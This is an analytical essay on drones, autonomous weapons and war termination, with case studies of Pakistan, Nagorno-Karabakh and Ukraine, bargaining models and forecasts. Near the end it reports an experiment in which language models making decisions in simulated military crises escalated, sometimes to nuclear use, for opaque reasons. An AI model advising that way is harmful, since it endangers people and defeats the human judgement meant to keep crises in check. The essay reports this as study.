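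The reduction looks larger when one measures the whole programme instead of single strikes. Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore estimate in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019) that the programme reduced insurgent attacks by 9 to 13 a month in the area it covered, where there had been about 21 a month in the year before. The damage from the strikes was too small to explain this fall, and Mir and Moore attribute much of it to militants changing their behaviour because they expected to be targeted next. This is what one would expect from Zegart's point about the certainty of punishment.

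Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, found that drone strikes that killed militants led to more attacks on civilians in Pakistan's cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect, so anger over them does not seem to be the cause. They argue that militants moved to the cities to escape the drones and turned to attacking civilians because they faced unfamiliar ground and a stronger state there.

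In *The Wane of Command*, Rigterink (2020) compared strikes that killed a militant leader with strikes that targeted one and missed, since luck largely determines whether a strike hits or misses. Groups whose leader died carried out between 48% and 70% more attacks in three of the following six months than groups whose leader survived. The increase included attacks on civilians and attacks no group claimed, which Rigterink takes as a sign that new leaders had trouble controlling their men.

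Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, used wind to estimate how drone strikes affected terrorism in Pakistan. Drones fly less on gusty days, and gusts should not otherwise affect what terrorists do later, so any difference in violence after calm and gusty days should come from the strikes. They conclude that 420 strikes between 2006 and 2016 caused 16% of all terrorist attacks there and 2,964 deaths, about seven per strike. They also found more anti-American protests and more online searches for extremist material after strikes. This conflicts with Aqil Shah's interviews in Pakistan, which produced no evidence that strikes significantly affected recruitment, according to a review by Butt (2019).

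Most of these findings can be true together because the researchers studied different places and periods and made different comparisons. Johnston and Sarbahi looked for displaced violence near the strikes and found slightly less violence there, which doesn't rule out displacement to Karachi, many hundreds of kilometres away. Rigterink compared hits with misses among groups that all lived under drones, so the comparison cannot detect the fear that Mir and Moore consider so important. A strike programme can also suppress violence overall even if killing a particular leader makes things worse.

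Suppose armed groups carry out 20 attacks a month in the tribal areas and 10 in the cities, and after drones arrive they carry out 10 and 16. A researcher who studies the tribal areas reports that attacks halved, while one who studies the cities reports a rise of 60%. Across the country, attacks fall from 30 a month to 26. But if an attack kills 5 people in the tribal areas and 10 in a crowded city, deaths rise from 200 a month to 210. The wind study is harder to reconcile with the others, because it covers the whole country and finds a large increase. Its estimate assumes that gusts affect militants only through drones, which the researchers could support but not prove.

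The strikes did not bring a settlement, and one of them disrupted peace talks. On 1 November 2013 a drone killed Hakimullah Mehsud, who had succeeded Baitullah, just as the Pakistani government was about to send a delegation to talk to the Pakistani Taliban. The group called off the talks. Killing the person who can order others to stop may make a settlement harder, and Rigterink's evidence about control suggests that the damage lasts for months. Later talks failed too, and in June 2014 the Pakistani army launched a ground offensive in North Waziristan. Using soldiers did not prevent attacks on civilians either. That December the Taliban killed about 150 people, most of them schoolchildren, at an army-run school in Peshawar and said it was revenge for the offensive.

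Militant violence in Pakistan then fell for several years, but rose again after the Afghan Taliban took Kabul in 2021. The drones badly weakened al-Qaeda's leadership in the region, which was the main American goal, but they were much less useful for making anyone agree to anything. The campaign's length and targets fit Gartzke's prediction, but the militants did not outlast American patience. Strikes fell from 122 in 2010 to 48 in 2012 as the United States found fewer targets, and the last known strike came in 2018.

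### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020

Armenian forces had held Nagorno-Karabakh, a mostly Armenian region inside Azerbaijan, and seven surrounding districts since a war in the 1990s. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020 with Turkish Bayraktar drones and Israeli loitering munitions. It also flew old An-2 biplanes without pilots over the Armenian lines, which tempted air defence crews to switch on their radars and reveal their positions. Within a few weeks drones had destroyed many of the Armenians' air defences, tanks and guns, and Azerbaijan published the videos.

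Azerbaijan lost almost 2,900 soldiers in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, about three for every four Armenian soldiers who died, although videos of its drone strikes made the war look one-sided. Its infantry still had to take each town. Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that the drones owed much of their success to old and poorly integrated Armenian air defences. Against better defences, Azerbaijan might have had to choose between losing its drones and attacking without them.

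The timing of Armenia's concession helps to separate the effect of drones from that of infantry. President Putin, who mediated, said that around 20 October Azerbaijan was ready to stop fighting if Azerbaijani refugees could return to the town of Shusha, which would have stayed under Armenian control. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, refused, although his army had by then spent more than three weeks under attack from drones it could do little to stop. In early November Azerbaijani light infantry climbed through forests and cliffs to Shusha and took it in close fighting, partly in fog that hampered the drones. The town overlooks the region's capital and the main road to Armenia. Pashinyan signed the ceasefire on the night of 9 November and said that more than 20,000 soldiers had faced encirclement.

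Armenia gave up Shusha, other parts of Nagorno-Karabakh and all the surrounding districts that it still held. The drones made this possible by destroying the guns and vehicles that could have stopped the advancing infantry. But Armenia rejected a milder deal when it had suffered only from the drones, and accepted a much worse one when soldiers were about to cut off its army. The loss of Shusha explains the speed of the collapse better than Zegart's view does.

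Armenian forces fired ballistic missiles at Ganja, Azerbaijan's second city, and rockets at the town of Barda, killing more than 40 civilians in all. Gartzke would expect such attacks from a side losing the battle. Retaliation is a simpler explanation, because Azerbaijan had been shelling Stepanakert, the capital of Armenian-held Nagorno-Karabakh, since the first day of the war. The attacks did not slow the Azerbaijani advance.

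The 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh settlement lasted less than three years. Russian peacekeepers did not prevent Azerbaijan's blockade of the region, which began in December 2022. On 19 September 2023 Azerbaijan attacked the part still under Armenian control, and the local Armenian authorities surrendered within a day. About 200 soldiers died on each side, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled. A concession can end a war quickly and still leave the loser unprotected, which gives other vulnerable governments a reason not to concede.

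### Losses in Ukraine

CSIS estimates that during much of the war in Ukraine, Russia, the invader, suffered two to three casualties for each Ukrainian one, counting the killed, wounded and missing. In the first half of 2026 the ratio probably rose to nearly eight to one. CSIS credits Ukrainian drones for much of the change, including a new type called the Hornet, which uses onboard AI to find and attack targets up to 150 kilometres away and costs about $6,000. Russian commanders also add to their losses by sending small groups of infantry into a zone 20 to 40 kilometres deep that drones watch constantly, while Ukraine usually avoids sending infantry into it on foot.

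Russia has roughly four times as many people as Ukraine. When Russia was losing two or three soldiers for each one Ukraine lost, Ukraine was still losing a larger share of its population. Russia loses the larger share only when the ratio exceeds about four to one, which seems to have happened only recently.

Ukraine's losses also appear to have fallen considerably in absolute terms. The CSIS total of 525,000 to 625,000 Ukrainian casualties averages 10,000 to 12,000 a month since the invasion. Russia lost 30,000 to 34,000 a month in 2026, so a rough ratio of eight to one implies only about 4,000 Ukrainian casualties a month. Drapatyi reported a further 25% fall in December, which would bring this to about 3,000 if his starting point was similar.

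Russian losses have been rising. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2026* (2026) cites a Ukrainian count of 42,860 Russian casualties in July, up from 26,090 in February. Ukrainian counts run high. President Zelensky's figure of almost 700,000 Russian deaths, for example, is at least 50% higher than CSIS's. But CSIS also reports that losses have been rising, and it thinks they now exceed recruitment, which is about 27,000 a month.

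By the CSIS figures, that shortfall is between 3,000 and 7,000 soldiers a month, or 36,000 to 84,000 a year. This is 5% to 12% of Russia's force of about 700,000 in and around Ukraine. The true loss is lower because many wounded soldiers return to duty. Russia can therefore continue at this rate for years, as long as it can keep attracting recruits at a price it can afford.

### The terms on each side

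Ukraine does not seem to be asking for more now than it did when it was losing three times as many soldiers, and Russia does not seem to be asking for less. If casualties set the terms that governments accept, both countries' demands should have changed.

The most recent talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States took place in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November. They were the first since February, according to Gutterman in *High Hurdles To Progress At New US-Ukraine-Russia Talks*. Zoria (2026) reports in *Day one in Abu Dhabi* that Russia still demanded the part of the Donetsk region it has not captured, and that its delegation wanted to discuss Europe's security order instead of a ceasefire. Dixon and Beznosiuk (2026) describe broader demands in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027*. They write that Russia wants all of four Ukrainian regions and wants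 Ukraine demilitarised and kept out of NATO, as it did at talks in Istanbul in 2025.

Ukraine's position has hardly moved either. It agreed to an unconditional 30-day ceasefire in March 2025, and that October it accepted the front line as the starting point for talks. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line and peace talks* (2026), Zelensky again offers to stop on the current line and calls this "a very big compromise". He still refuses to hand over the rest of Donetsk.

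There are a few signs of movement. Euronews' *Ukraine and Russia show 'a little bit of flexibility' on territory* (2026) relayed a hopeful account as the talks opened. But according to Meduza's *Russia–Ukraine peace talks conclude in Abu Dhabi with prisoner exchange agreement* (2026), the American envoy Jared Kushner said afterwards that territory was still the hardest question, but that he saw significant progress on security guarantees for Ukraine. The Russian negotiator, Vladimir Medinsky, said that "every inch of our land will be returned to Russia". The two sides agreed in principle on a large prisoner exchange. Fenbert's *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (2026) reports that in early December the two sides still had no date for another round.

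Russia's heavy losses and slow advance show why Ukraine refuses to give up Donetsk. The Institute for the Study of War calculates that Russia suffered 353 casualties in July for each square kilometre that it seized or infiltrated. If Ukraine holds about 5,000 square kilometres of the region, roughly as much as at the end of 2025, Russia would need more than three years to take it by force at July's rate and would suffer almost 1.8 million casualties. If only the land that Russia fully seized is counted, the rate rises to 1,132 casualties per square kilometre, and the time to eleven years. Russia is asking for this land in return for a ceasefire, and Ukraine would be giving up its strongest fortifications to a government that it does not trust.

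The same figures should persuade Russia to ask for less. They have not, perhaps because President Putin doesn't believe them. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said in December that Putin receives a much rosier assessment than American intelligence supports, according to *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails* (Culverwell, 2026). This overconfidence may begin inside the Russian government, whose officers have little to gain by reporting failure.

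Ukraine has little reason to demand more in negotiations because machines have made it less deadly for Ukraine to hold its line, but not much easier to take land back. CSIS finds that the war heavily favours the defender, and that Ukrainian and Russian offensives in 2026 moved at between 50 and 90 metres a day. Lower losses do let Ukraine refuse a bad deal for longer.

A country can need peace badly even when its soldiers die less often than the enemy's. Ukraine has the safer army, yet it wants a ceasefire and Russia does not. Drones protect Ukraine's infantry better than its cities. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 20, 2026* (2026) cites a United Nations count of at least 293 civilians killed and 1,990 injured in June.

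### Strikes on cities and energy

Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities and power stations resemble what Gartzke predicts when one side's soldiers become hard to kill, but the timing does not fit very well. Russia began its campaign against the power grid in October 2022, when Ukraine was suffering one casualty for every two or three Russian ones. By the Ukrainian air force's counts, Russia launched about 11,000 long-range drones in 2024 and more than 50,000 in 2025. Most of that increase came before the casualty ratio jumped in 2026.

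Simpler causes explain more of Russia's attacks on Ukrainian civilians. Russia can now make long-range drones cheaply and in large numbers, while Ukraine is short of interceptors, especially the American PAC-3 missiles that can stop ballistic missiles. Winter makes power cuts more dangerous. The front has barely moved, so Russia is looking for another way to win. *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), by Alexander Downes, found that governments tend to attack civilians when a costly stalemate makes them desperate to win or to save their own soldiers' lives, and also when they want to annex land. These conditions all apply to Russia, and they can arise even if the other side has no machines. Gartzke's mechanism could be one source of the desperation, but crewed artillery and trenches produced the same kind of stalemate in the First World War.

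Ukraine also strikes far behind the front, although its army is the safer one. CSIS counted more than 20,000 incidents involving Ukrainian strikes on Russian targets, including refineries, arms factories and railways, some of them thousands of kilometres away. The strikes have caused petrol shortages and power cuts in Crimea. They differ from attacks on flats because they mostly hit military and industrial targets, but they show that a side may strike the rear even when it is not losing the infantry war. Both governments do so because cheap drones can now reach targets there.

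Attacks on civilian infrastructure have a poor record of forcing concessions. Robert Pape argued in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that air campaigns succeed when they stop the enemy from carrying out its military plan, and seldom when they only punish its civilians. So far Ukraine fits this pattern, since Zelensky has not changed his answer on Donetsk after four winters of attacks. Russia has refused to end them. Zelensky says it rejected truces covering energy and the Black Sea throughout 2026, and that its delegation in Abu Dhabi claimed to have no mandate to discuss them. Dixon and Beznosiuk describe the same refusal. Ukraine's strikes on refineries are hurting Russia too, so a truce sparing both countries' energy systems should have appealed to Russia if it were attacking the grid only because it could not reach Ukrainian soldiers. Its refusal makes more sense if it expects to win by freezing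 Ukraine.

### What makes warring governments negotiate

CSIS reports that 30% of the wars between states since 1945 ended after a ceasefire, 21% in a victory for one side, 16% in a peace agreement and the rest in other ways. Talks do not always mean that a war is about to end. In *Talking While Fighting* (2020), the political scientist Eric Min compared daily records of fighting and diplomacy in wars between states over nearly two centuries. He found that talks helped to end wars when the fighting had clearly gone one side's way, but were more likely to accompany further war when the fighting was indecisive.

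Min's explanation in *Words of War* (2025) is that governments also negotiate for reasons other than peace, such as gaining time to rearm or blaming the other side for prolonging the war. Outside powers have pressed harder for talks since 1945, so governments hold more insincere ones. Dixon and Beznosiuk accuse Russia of using the talks to divide Washington from Europe and delay new sanctions and weapons. Fenbert reports that Britain and France accused it of "blatant stalling tactics" on 4 December. These accusations come from Ukraine's side, but they fit Min's findings for a front that neither army can break.

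The findings also suggest that drones might lengthen a war by making any advance deadly. The battlefield then stays indecisive, and neither government gets the bad news that would make it settle. In Nagorno-Karabakh drones had the opposite effect, because only one side could use them freely and they opened the way for its advance. Their effect on a war's length seems to depend on whether they help an army advance or only help it stop the enemy's advance.

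Territory is the first alternative to machines as an explanation for how these wars ended. In Kosovo and Nagorno-Karabakh, the exposed side conceded when it was losing land or might soon lose it, and the militants in Pakistan lost their bases to an army, not to drones. Land is also harder to share than money when both sides claim all of it. Russia's constitution now lists four Ukrainian regions as Russian, including cities that Russian troops have never held, so Putin could not drop the claim without a public reversal.

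The outcomes of these wars match outside aid at least as closely as they match casualties. Milošević conceded after Russia stopped backing him. Russia did not fight for the Armenians in 2020, since its treaty with Armenia did not cover Nagorno-Karabakh, while Turkey helped Azerbaijan. In 2023 nobody came to the Armenians' aid. Ukraine and Russia both still have partners. Western countries arm and finance Ukraine, North Korea has sent Russia soldiers and shells, and China buys Russian oil. Each government can reasonably hope that the other's support will run out first, which gives it a reason to keep fighting even if the front does not move. CSIS recommends more military aid for Ukraine and tighter sanctions on Russian oil because it expects Putin to keep fighting unless the war does him more harm.

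How long a war lasts may depend heavily on the leader's own prospects. Sarah Croco argued in *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011) that leaders who are responsible for starting a war fight longer because their people are more likely to punish them for losing it. Milošević lost power sixteen months after he conceded in Kosovo, and died in a prison cell in The Hague. Pashinyan, who had inherited Armenia's conflict with Azerbaijan, signed a humiliating deal and faced furious protests, but won an election seven months later. Dixon and Beznosiuk argue that Putin, who started his war, cannot risk negotiating seriously because any settlement short of victory would expose the war's losses.

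Hein Goemans argues in *War and Punishment* (2000) that leaders who rule by a mixture of repression and consent have the most reason to gamble on a losing war, because even a modest defeat can lead to their imprisonment or death. A dictator with a strong enough police force can survive a modest defeat and therefore accept one. Russia has become much more repressive since 2022, and the state controls what most Russians see on television, so Putin could probably present the land he already holds as a victory. If he can, he keeps fighting more because of what he still expects to win than because he fears for his position.

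Ratcliffe's forecast could help tell these explanations apart. He thinks Putin has promised that Ukraine will fall this winter and would have to consider diplomacy if it does not. If Russia softens its terms in the spring while Putin is as secure as ever and his monthly losses are no higher, that would suggest he had been waiting for the cold to defeat Ukraine. If Ukraine's grid survives the winter and Russia's terms stay the same, fear for his own position or trust in his partners' support would be a better explanation.

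## What changes when both sides have the machines

Azerbaijan needed its drone advantage for only 44 days in 2020. In a longer war, the other side has time to build its own machines. How much casualty asymmetry matters therefore depends on how long it lasts, which depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to rivals, smaller states and armed groups.

### A lead of about a year

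Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's machines quickly. Russia began launching Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones at Ukrainian cities in the autumn of 2022, and by early 2024 Ukraine was hitting Russian oil refineries with long-range drones. In 2024 Russian units introduced FPV drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind them, so there is no radio link to jam. Ukrainian units were flying similar drones in large numbers within about a year.

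Defences catch up too. Russia now sends many jet-powered Shaheds, which are faster than the propeller-driven kind. According to President Zelensky, Russia launched more than 2,730 of them in September, and Ukraine was intercepting about 55%, compared with over 90% of the slower ones (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). On those figures, about 1,200 got through. By October the share getting through had fallen to a third (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). A Ukrainian air defence brigade says that one of its ground robots shot down a jet Shahed on 23 November.

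Russia also has ground robots. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that Ukraine's General Staff has counted only 3,213 since 2022. The 4,000 figure may include robots that Russia repaired and sent out again, but on either count Russia has fielded thousands. Ukraine also says that these losses force Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs. If so, an army that cannot protect its robots will eventually lose the soldiers who replace them.

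Early in November 2026, Ukraine's Third Army Corps sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers against Russian positions near Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* relays the details from Russian Telegram channels. Two of the robots carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried a pair of anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to detonate at the positions. Russian drones stopped the assault. Axe thinks the defeat matters little, because Ukrainian factories are making tens of thousands of such machines and a later wave could succeed.

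What changes depends on how much each side spends. Suppose a Ukrainian ground robot costs $20,000 and Russia needs ten $500 FPV drones to stop it. Russia then spends $5,000 to destroy $20,000 of equipment, and it can keep doing so longer than Ukraine can keep attacking. If the robots reach the trench one time in three and take it without any Ukrainian deaths, Ukraine may still think the money well spent. Nobody outside the two armies knows the real numbers, and one assault is too little evidence to estimate them.

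### Who else has them

Zelensky said in July that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aiming for 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. A November estimate in РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) puts this year's output of FPV drones alone at 8 to 9 million, or about 12 for every Russian soldier in and around Ukraine. The Pentagon admits that the United States is far behind Ukraine in drone production (Zakharchenko, 2026, *Pentagon Admits US Is Far Behind Ukraine in Drone Production*), so the richest army does not automatically have the most machines.

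The two countries are closer in long-range drones. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts Ukraine's output at about 300 a day in August. According to Katola's *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them* (2026), Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia has ordered more than 100,000 drones this year, or about 275 a day, and calls the order a bet on exhausting Ukraine's air defences. Both countries plan to make more. Vivdych's *Russia's secret drone math* (2026) describes leaked documents about a carbon fibre plant in Tatarstan that could supply 28,000 more drone bodies a year and raise Russia's Shahed-type output by 78% by 2029. That would mean Russia now makes only about 36,000 Shahed-type drones a year, so the order for 100,000 probably includes many cheaper decoys.

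Ukraine is also sharing the technology with its partners. By late September it had signed 11 agreements on drones with other countries, the latest with Finland. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) mentions an agreement that gives Britain access to Ukrainian battlefield data for developing swarms of AI drones.

*Who's Prone to Drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) found that 18 countries acquired armed drones like the Reaper between 2011 and 2019, often from China. Armies can now build FPV drones from commercial parts, so a count that included those would cover far more countries. ACLED, which records political violence around the world, has also counted several hundred armed groups that used drones in the five years to 2025, from the Houthis, who can hit Tel Aviv, to village militias that drop grenades from hobby aircraft.

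The AI needed for autonomous weapons is also spreading. Epoch AI estimated that the best openly released models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading ones by about a year in 2024 and about three months in late 2025, though it measured the gap differently each time. But the largest models are of limited use in autonomous weapons such as drones, which have little room or power for computing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of the V-Bat, an American drone that can fly in autonomous swarms. Its AI ran on a small commercial chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls at the time began at 4,800 trillion. The researchers conclude that restricting chips or AI research would not stop autonomous weapons from spreading. Armies are more likely to lack good military data for training the AI, which is why Ukraine's partners want its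 battlefield data.

A rich country may keep a lead of a year or so over a rival with factories and engineers. Its lead over a poor country or an armed group will usually last longer, though it may not be permanent. In October 2023 rebel groups in north-eastern Myanmar used cheap drones to bomb army outposts and overran many of them. By 2025 the army had obtained Chinese drones and jammers and was retaking towns. The rebels' advantage in the air had lasted less than two years, though Chinese pressure on them also helped the army.

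### When neither side loses much by fighting

In the earlier bargaining examples, only A had machines, and the two sides usually agreed about who would win. Now suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.65 and B puts it at 0.55. A will accept any share of the prize above 0.65 minus its cost of war. B will let A have any share below 0.55 plus B's cost.

| Cost of war to A | Cost of war to B | Least A will accept | Most B will give | Deals that both prefer to war |
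|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.63 to 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.57 | None |

When only A has machines, it can demand more, but a deal is still possible. When B gets machines too, no deal is possible, although neither side has become more hostile or more confident. A deal exists only if the two sides' costs of fighting add up to more than their disagreement about A's chance of winning, which here is 0.10. With soldiers, the costs add up to 0.40, so the two governments could disagree by almost that much and still make peace. With machines on both sides, the costs add up to 0.04, so a disagreement of only 0.04 is enough for war.

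In this example, B is better off once it has machines, because it no longer has to give up as much of the prize to avoid a war. But the two sides are more likely to fight once B catches up, which is the reverse of what complaints about one-sided war might lead one to expect.

In this model, peace depends on how close the two sides' estimates are, and machines could move them in either direction. Surveillance drones can bring them closer. Software pushes them apart, because satellite images can reveal how many tanks a country has but not how well a swarm chooses its targets, which an update can change overnight. Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that countries be open about the broad capabilities of their autonomous weapons and disclose where they deploy them. This would help by narrowing the disagreement. But a government that explains how its weapons recognise a target also helps its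 rival to fool them, so governments will probably disclose less than is needed to keep the peace.

Each side also learns about the other by fighting. Suppose after a month of battles between machines, A puts its chance of winning at 0.61 and B puts A's chance at 0.59. Their estimates then differ by 0.02, and any deal between 0.59 and 0.61 suits both. A war that starts because each side overrates its own machines might therefore be short. Gartzke points out that battles between robots show whose robots are better, but not how much either government would suffer to get its way. If the two sides disagree about that, the machines could fight for years without settling the dispute.

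### What the loser can still do

Gartzke calls a war between two robot armies "two-sided techno-war". It can settle a dispute only if both governments treat the result as final, but a government that expects to lose has strong reason to reject it. If B's robots are losing and A attacks only robots, B would do better to attack something else, such as A's cities.

Even if B keeps to the rules and loses its whole robot army to A, its people are unhurt and nobody has occupied its territory. Gartzke thinks B may then concede if it cares little about the dispute. Otherwise it can refuse, as Saddam Hussein refused to leave Kuwait during weeks of bombing in 1991. A's victory would then be temporary, because B can build more robots, and its engineers may make them better after seeing what went wrong with the first ones.

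A therefore has to stop B from rebuilding. In older wars a victor might seize land and people, because armies needed farms and recruits. An army of machines needs factories, so Gartzke expects the winner to capture or destroy those. Such attacks need not kill many people, especially if robots also work in the factories. But B can still refuse to concede after losing its last factory. If the issue matters enough to B, A will have to hurt people to make B concede. Gartzke concludes that both sides in such a war will be tempted to attack civilians, and points out that the Allies made a similar choice in the Second World War. Britain and the United States had invested in bombers partly to avoid another trench war, found that they could not hit factories accurately, and ended up bombing cities.

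The war in Ukraine is only a partial test, because both armies still depend on soldiers and have lost a great many. Both sides attack each other's factories and energy supplies, but they began doing so when robots hardly mattered at the front. Zelensky says Russia is also targeting data centres and communications to cut Ukrainians off from the internet, and strikes on Kyiv on 26 September caused outages across the city. A clearer test would be a war in which both governments kept nearly all their soldiers out of reach from the start.

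Gartzke's argument also changes the bargaining example. If both governments expect the fighting to reach their cities, each will put its cost of war above 0.02. If each adds 0.10 for the damage it expects there, its cost rises to 0.12, and deals between 0.53 and 0.67 are possible again. So a war of this kind is most likely between governments that expect to lose only machines, an expectation that is mistaken if Gartzke is right.

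### Machines, money and industry

War between machines is still expensive, so replacing soldiers with them may save lives without saving much money. According to Zelensky, who cited Russian documents obtained by Ukrainian intelligence, Russia plans to spend $12 billion in 2027 on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions alone. At about 80 roubles to the dollar, that is roughly 7% of the 13 trillion roubles that Russia budgeted for defence in 2026. It is also more than the 800 billion roubles it would take to pay 400,000 recruits signing bonuses of 2 million roubles each.

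Ukraine's burden is far heavier for its size. Its 2026 budget set aside 2.8 trillion hryvnias for defence, about 27% of expected GDP. Powers reports that Ukraine's procurement agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones in 2026 as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Foreign money makes much of this possible. The European Union paid Ukraine 1.2 billion euros on 7 October, and Ukraine could draw on another 15.4 billion in defence support before the end of the year.

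Gartzke accepts part of this reply. He writes that a society which lost its industries, infrastructure and information systems would suffer deeply even if nobody died. How much difference this makes depends on what war cost before the machines. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that deaths account for 0.16 of each side's cost and money for 0.04, and that machines prevent 90% of the deaths. Each side's cost falls to 0.056, not 0.02. Together the two costs are 0.112, slightly more than the disagreement of 0.10, so a narrow range of deals remains possible, from 0.594 to 0.606. If the machines themselves add 0.02 to each side's cost, the range widens to 0.574 to 0.626.

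The financial cost of war could therefore prevent some wars that fear of casualties no longer prevents, but it is probably a weaker restraint. A government can borrow, so voters may not pay until years later. It can also get allies to pay, as Ukraine does, or spend from funds that few people watch. Taxpayers rarely know what they paid for a drone, whereas parents whose child has died in a war know what they lost. This restraint will also weaken if automated factories make the machines much cheaper.

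### Three forecasts

Forecasts about stability differ mainly in how many countries they assume will have the machines. None of the forecasts below includes a number, so the best way to test them is to identify the assumption about casualties each one depends on and what would show it to be wrong.

| Who has the machines | Forecast | Assumption about casualties | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
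| One leader | Strong states invade weak ones more often | Fear of losing soldiers is preventing some of these invasions now | A state builds a large machine army and starts no more wars than before |
| Equal rivals | Small clashes become more common, and some of them widen | Leaders avoid small clashes mainly because soldiers might die in them | Clashes do not become more common, or they do for many years and none widens |
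| Many states and armed groups | Weak actors attack more and hold out for longer | Groups often stop because they run short of people willing to risk their lives | Groups with drones attack no more, and last no longer, than similar groups without them |

The first two forecasts come from Simmons-Edler and colleagues. They add, about the case of a single leader, that over the past century dominance in a new military technology has not always brought stability and has sometimes brought more small wars and terrorism. This fits Gartzke's prediction about the exposed side. Zegart's argument suggests the opposite, because if the exposed side gives in quickly, wars with a single leader would be short or unnecessary. But her argument covers only states with armed drones facing states without them, and there are fewer such pairs each year.

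Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that if one country came close to dominating advanced AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects to stop it, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The reasoning resembles Fearon's case in which a state fights now because its rival will be stronger later. The forecast assumes that a government will tolerate sabotage that kills few people, or at least will not answer it with a major war. If a government responded to the destruction of a data centre as it would to the killing of its citizens, that would be evidence against this assumption. Russia's attacks on data centres in Kyiv don't test it, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war.

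Lin-Greenberg is the main opponent of Simmons-Edler and colleagues on what happens between equal rivals. Both expect more clashes, but they disagree about whether those clashes would escalate. In Lin-Greenberg's wargames, officers were much less willing to retaliate for a lost drone than for a lost crew. Gartzke's view is in between. He expects rivals to be in almost constant low-level conflict, each daring the other to go further, with one side usually backing down. A war that began with the loss of a machine and grew without any deaths would be strong evidence against Lin-Greenberg. The nearest case so far is the American strikes on Iran in May 2026, but the two countries had been fighting each other only weeks before.

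The defenders' advantage in Ukraine suggests a more hopeful forecast for rivals who share a land border. If other governments conclude that an invasion would stall under enemy drones, fewer of them should attempt one. This forecast assumes that an advancing army loses many soldiers, or at least more machines than it can replace. Robots could undermine it by taking the soldiers' place, though the failure of the 28 robots near Lyman suggests they cannot do this yet. If a later force of robots broke through a well-defended line and held the ground, the forecast would look much weaker.

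The price of the machines also matters. Gartzke recalls that before the First World War Britain and Germany built great fleets, which then spent most of the war in port because neither side dared to lose them. A country whose security depended on a few hundred expensive autonomous aircraft and ships might be equally reluctant to use them. That could deter war, or it could send soldiers back to the front to fight without the machines. A country that makes 8 million FPV drones a year has no such reason to hold them back.

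The third forecast depends on cheap machines like these. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie 2025), a review of dangers from AI, argues that AI removes bottlenecks in general, so one motivated person might do what once took a team of experts and a lot of money. By the same argument, an armed group could fight with fewer fighters. Recruitment does seem to limit many groups, but so do money, territory and local support, and drones supply none of these.

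Cheap machines also help weak states defend themselves. Ukraine has held most of its front against a country with four times its population, largely by using drones, and a smaller state that could make a million drones a year would be much harder to invade. The spread of machines may therefore lead to fewer invasions of weak states but more attacks by armed groups. Whether that is more stable depends on whether one worries more about large wars or frequent small ones. It also depends on defences against drones. Some Ukrainian interceptor drones cost less than $2,000 each, so a government with a modest budget could afford many, but it would still need radars and trained crews to use them.

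### From remote control to autonomy

Nearly all the evidence about crises, public opinion and morale comes from drones that a person steers. Some of it should also apply to autonomous weapons. Nobody dies when one is shot down, so its owner should still have less reason to retaliate. Other findings may not apply, because they depend on a person being at the controls.

Restraint after a shootdown needs time. In Lin-Greenberg's games the teams had half an hour to discuss their response, and in 2019 President Trump had time to call off his strikes on Iran. A swarm under orders to defend itself might destroy the missile battery and kill its crew within seconds, before anyone in the government that launched it had decided to retaliate. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a RAND wargame set in a future crisis in East Asia, in which the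 speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The report also warns that machines may be bad at recognising when an opponent is trying to calm things down. This was one game with imaginary weapons, but it is more relevant to a conflict in which both sides have autonomous weapons than any study of Predators.

AI may also influence the people who make the decisions. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024) in which language models making military decisions in simulated crises tended to escalate, sometimes as far as using nuclear weapons, for reasons that were hard to follow. Those models are several generations old, and newer ones may behave differently. But the officers in Lin-Greenberg's games had no AI adviser, so their caution is not a good guide to what staff would recommend with one.

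Autonomy could also change how firmly a government commits itself by sending a machine. A government can call back a remotely piloted drone. Sending a weapon that will attack once launched and cannot be recalled is a much firmer commitment, rather like stationing American troops in Berlin during the Cold War. That might make a threat more believable, but it would also remove the chance to stop after the other side has offered to give way. On the other hand, a government could blame an attack on a software fault, which would give both sides an excuse to let the matter drop if the other side believed it.

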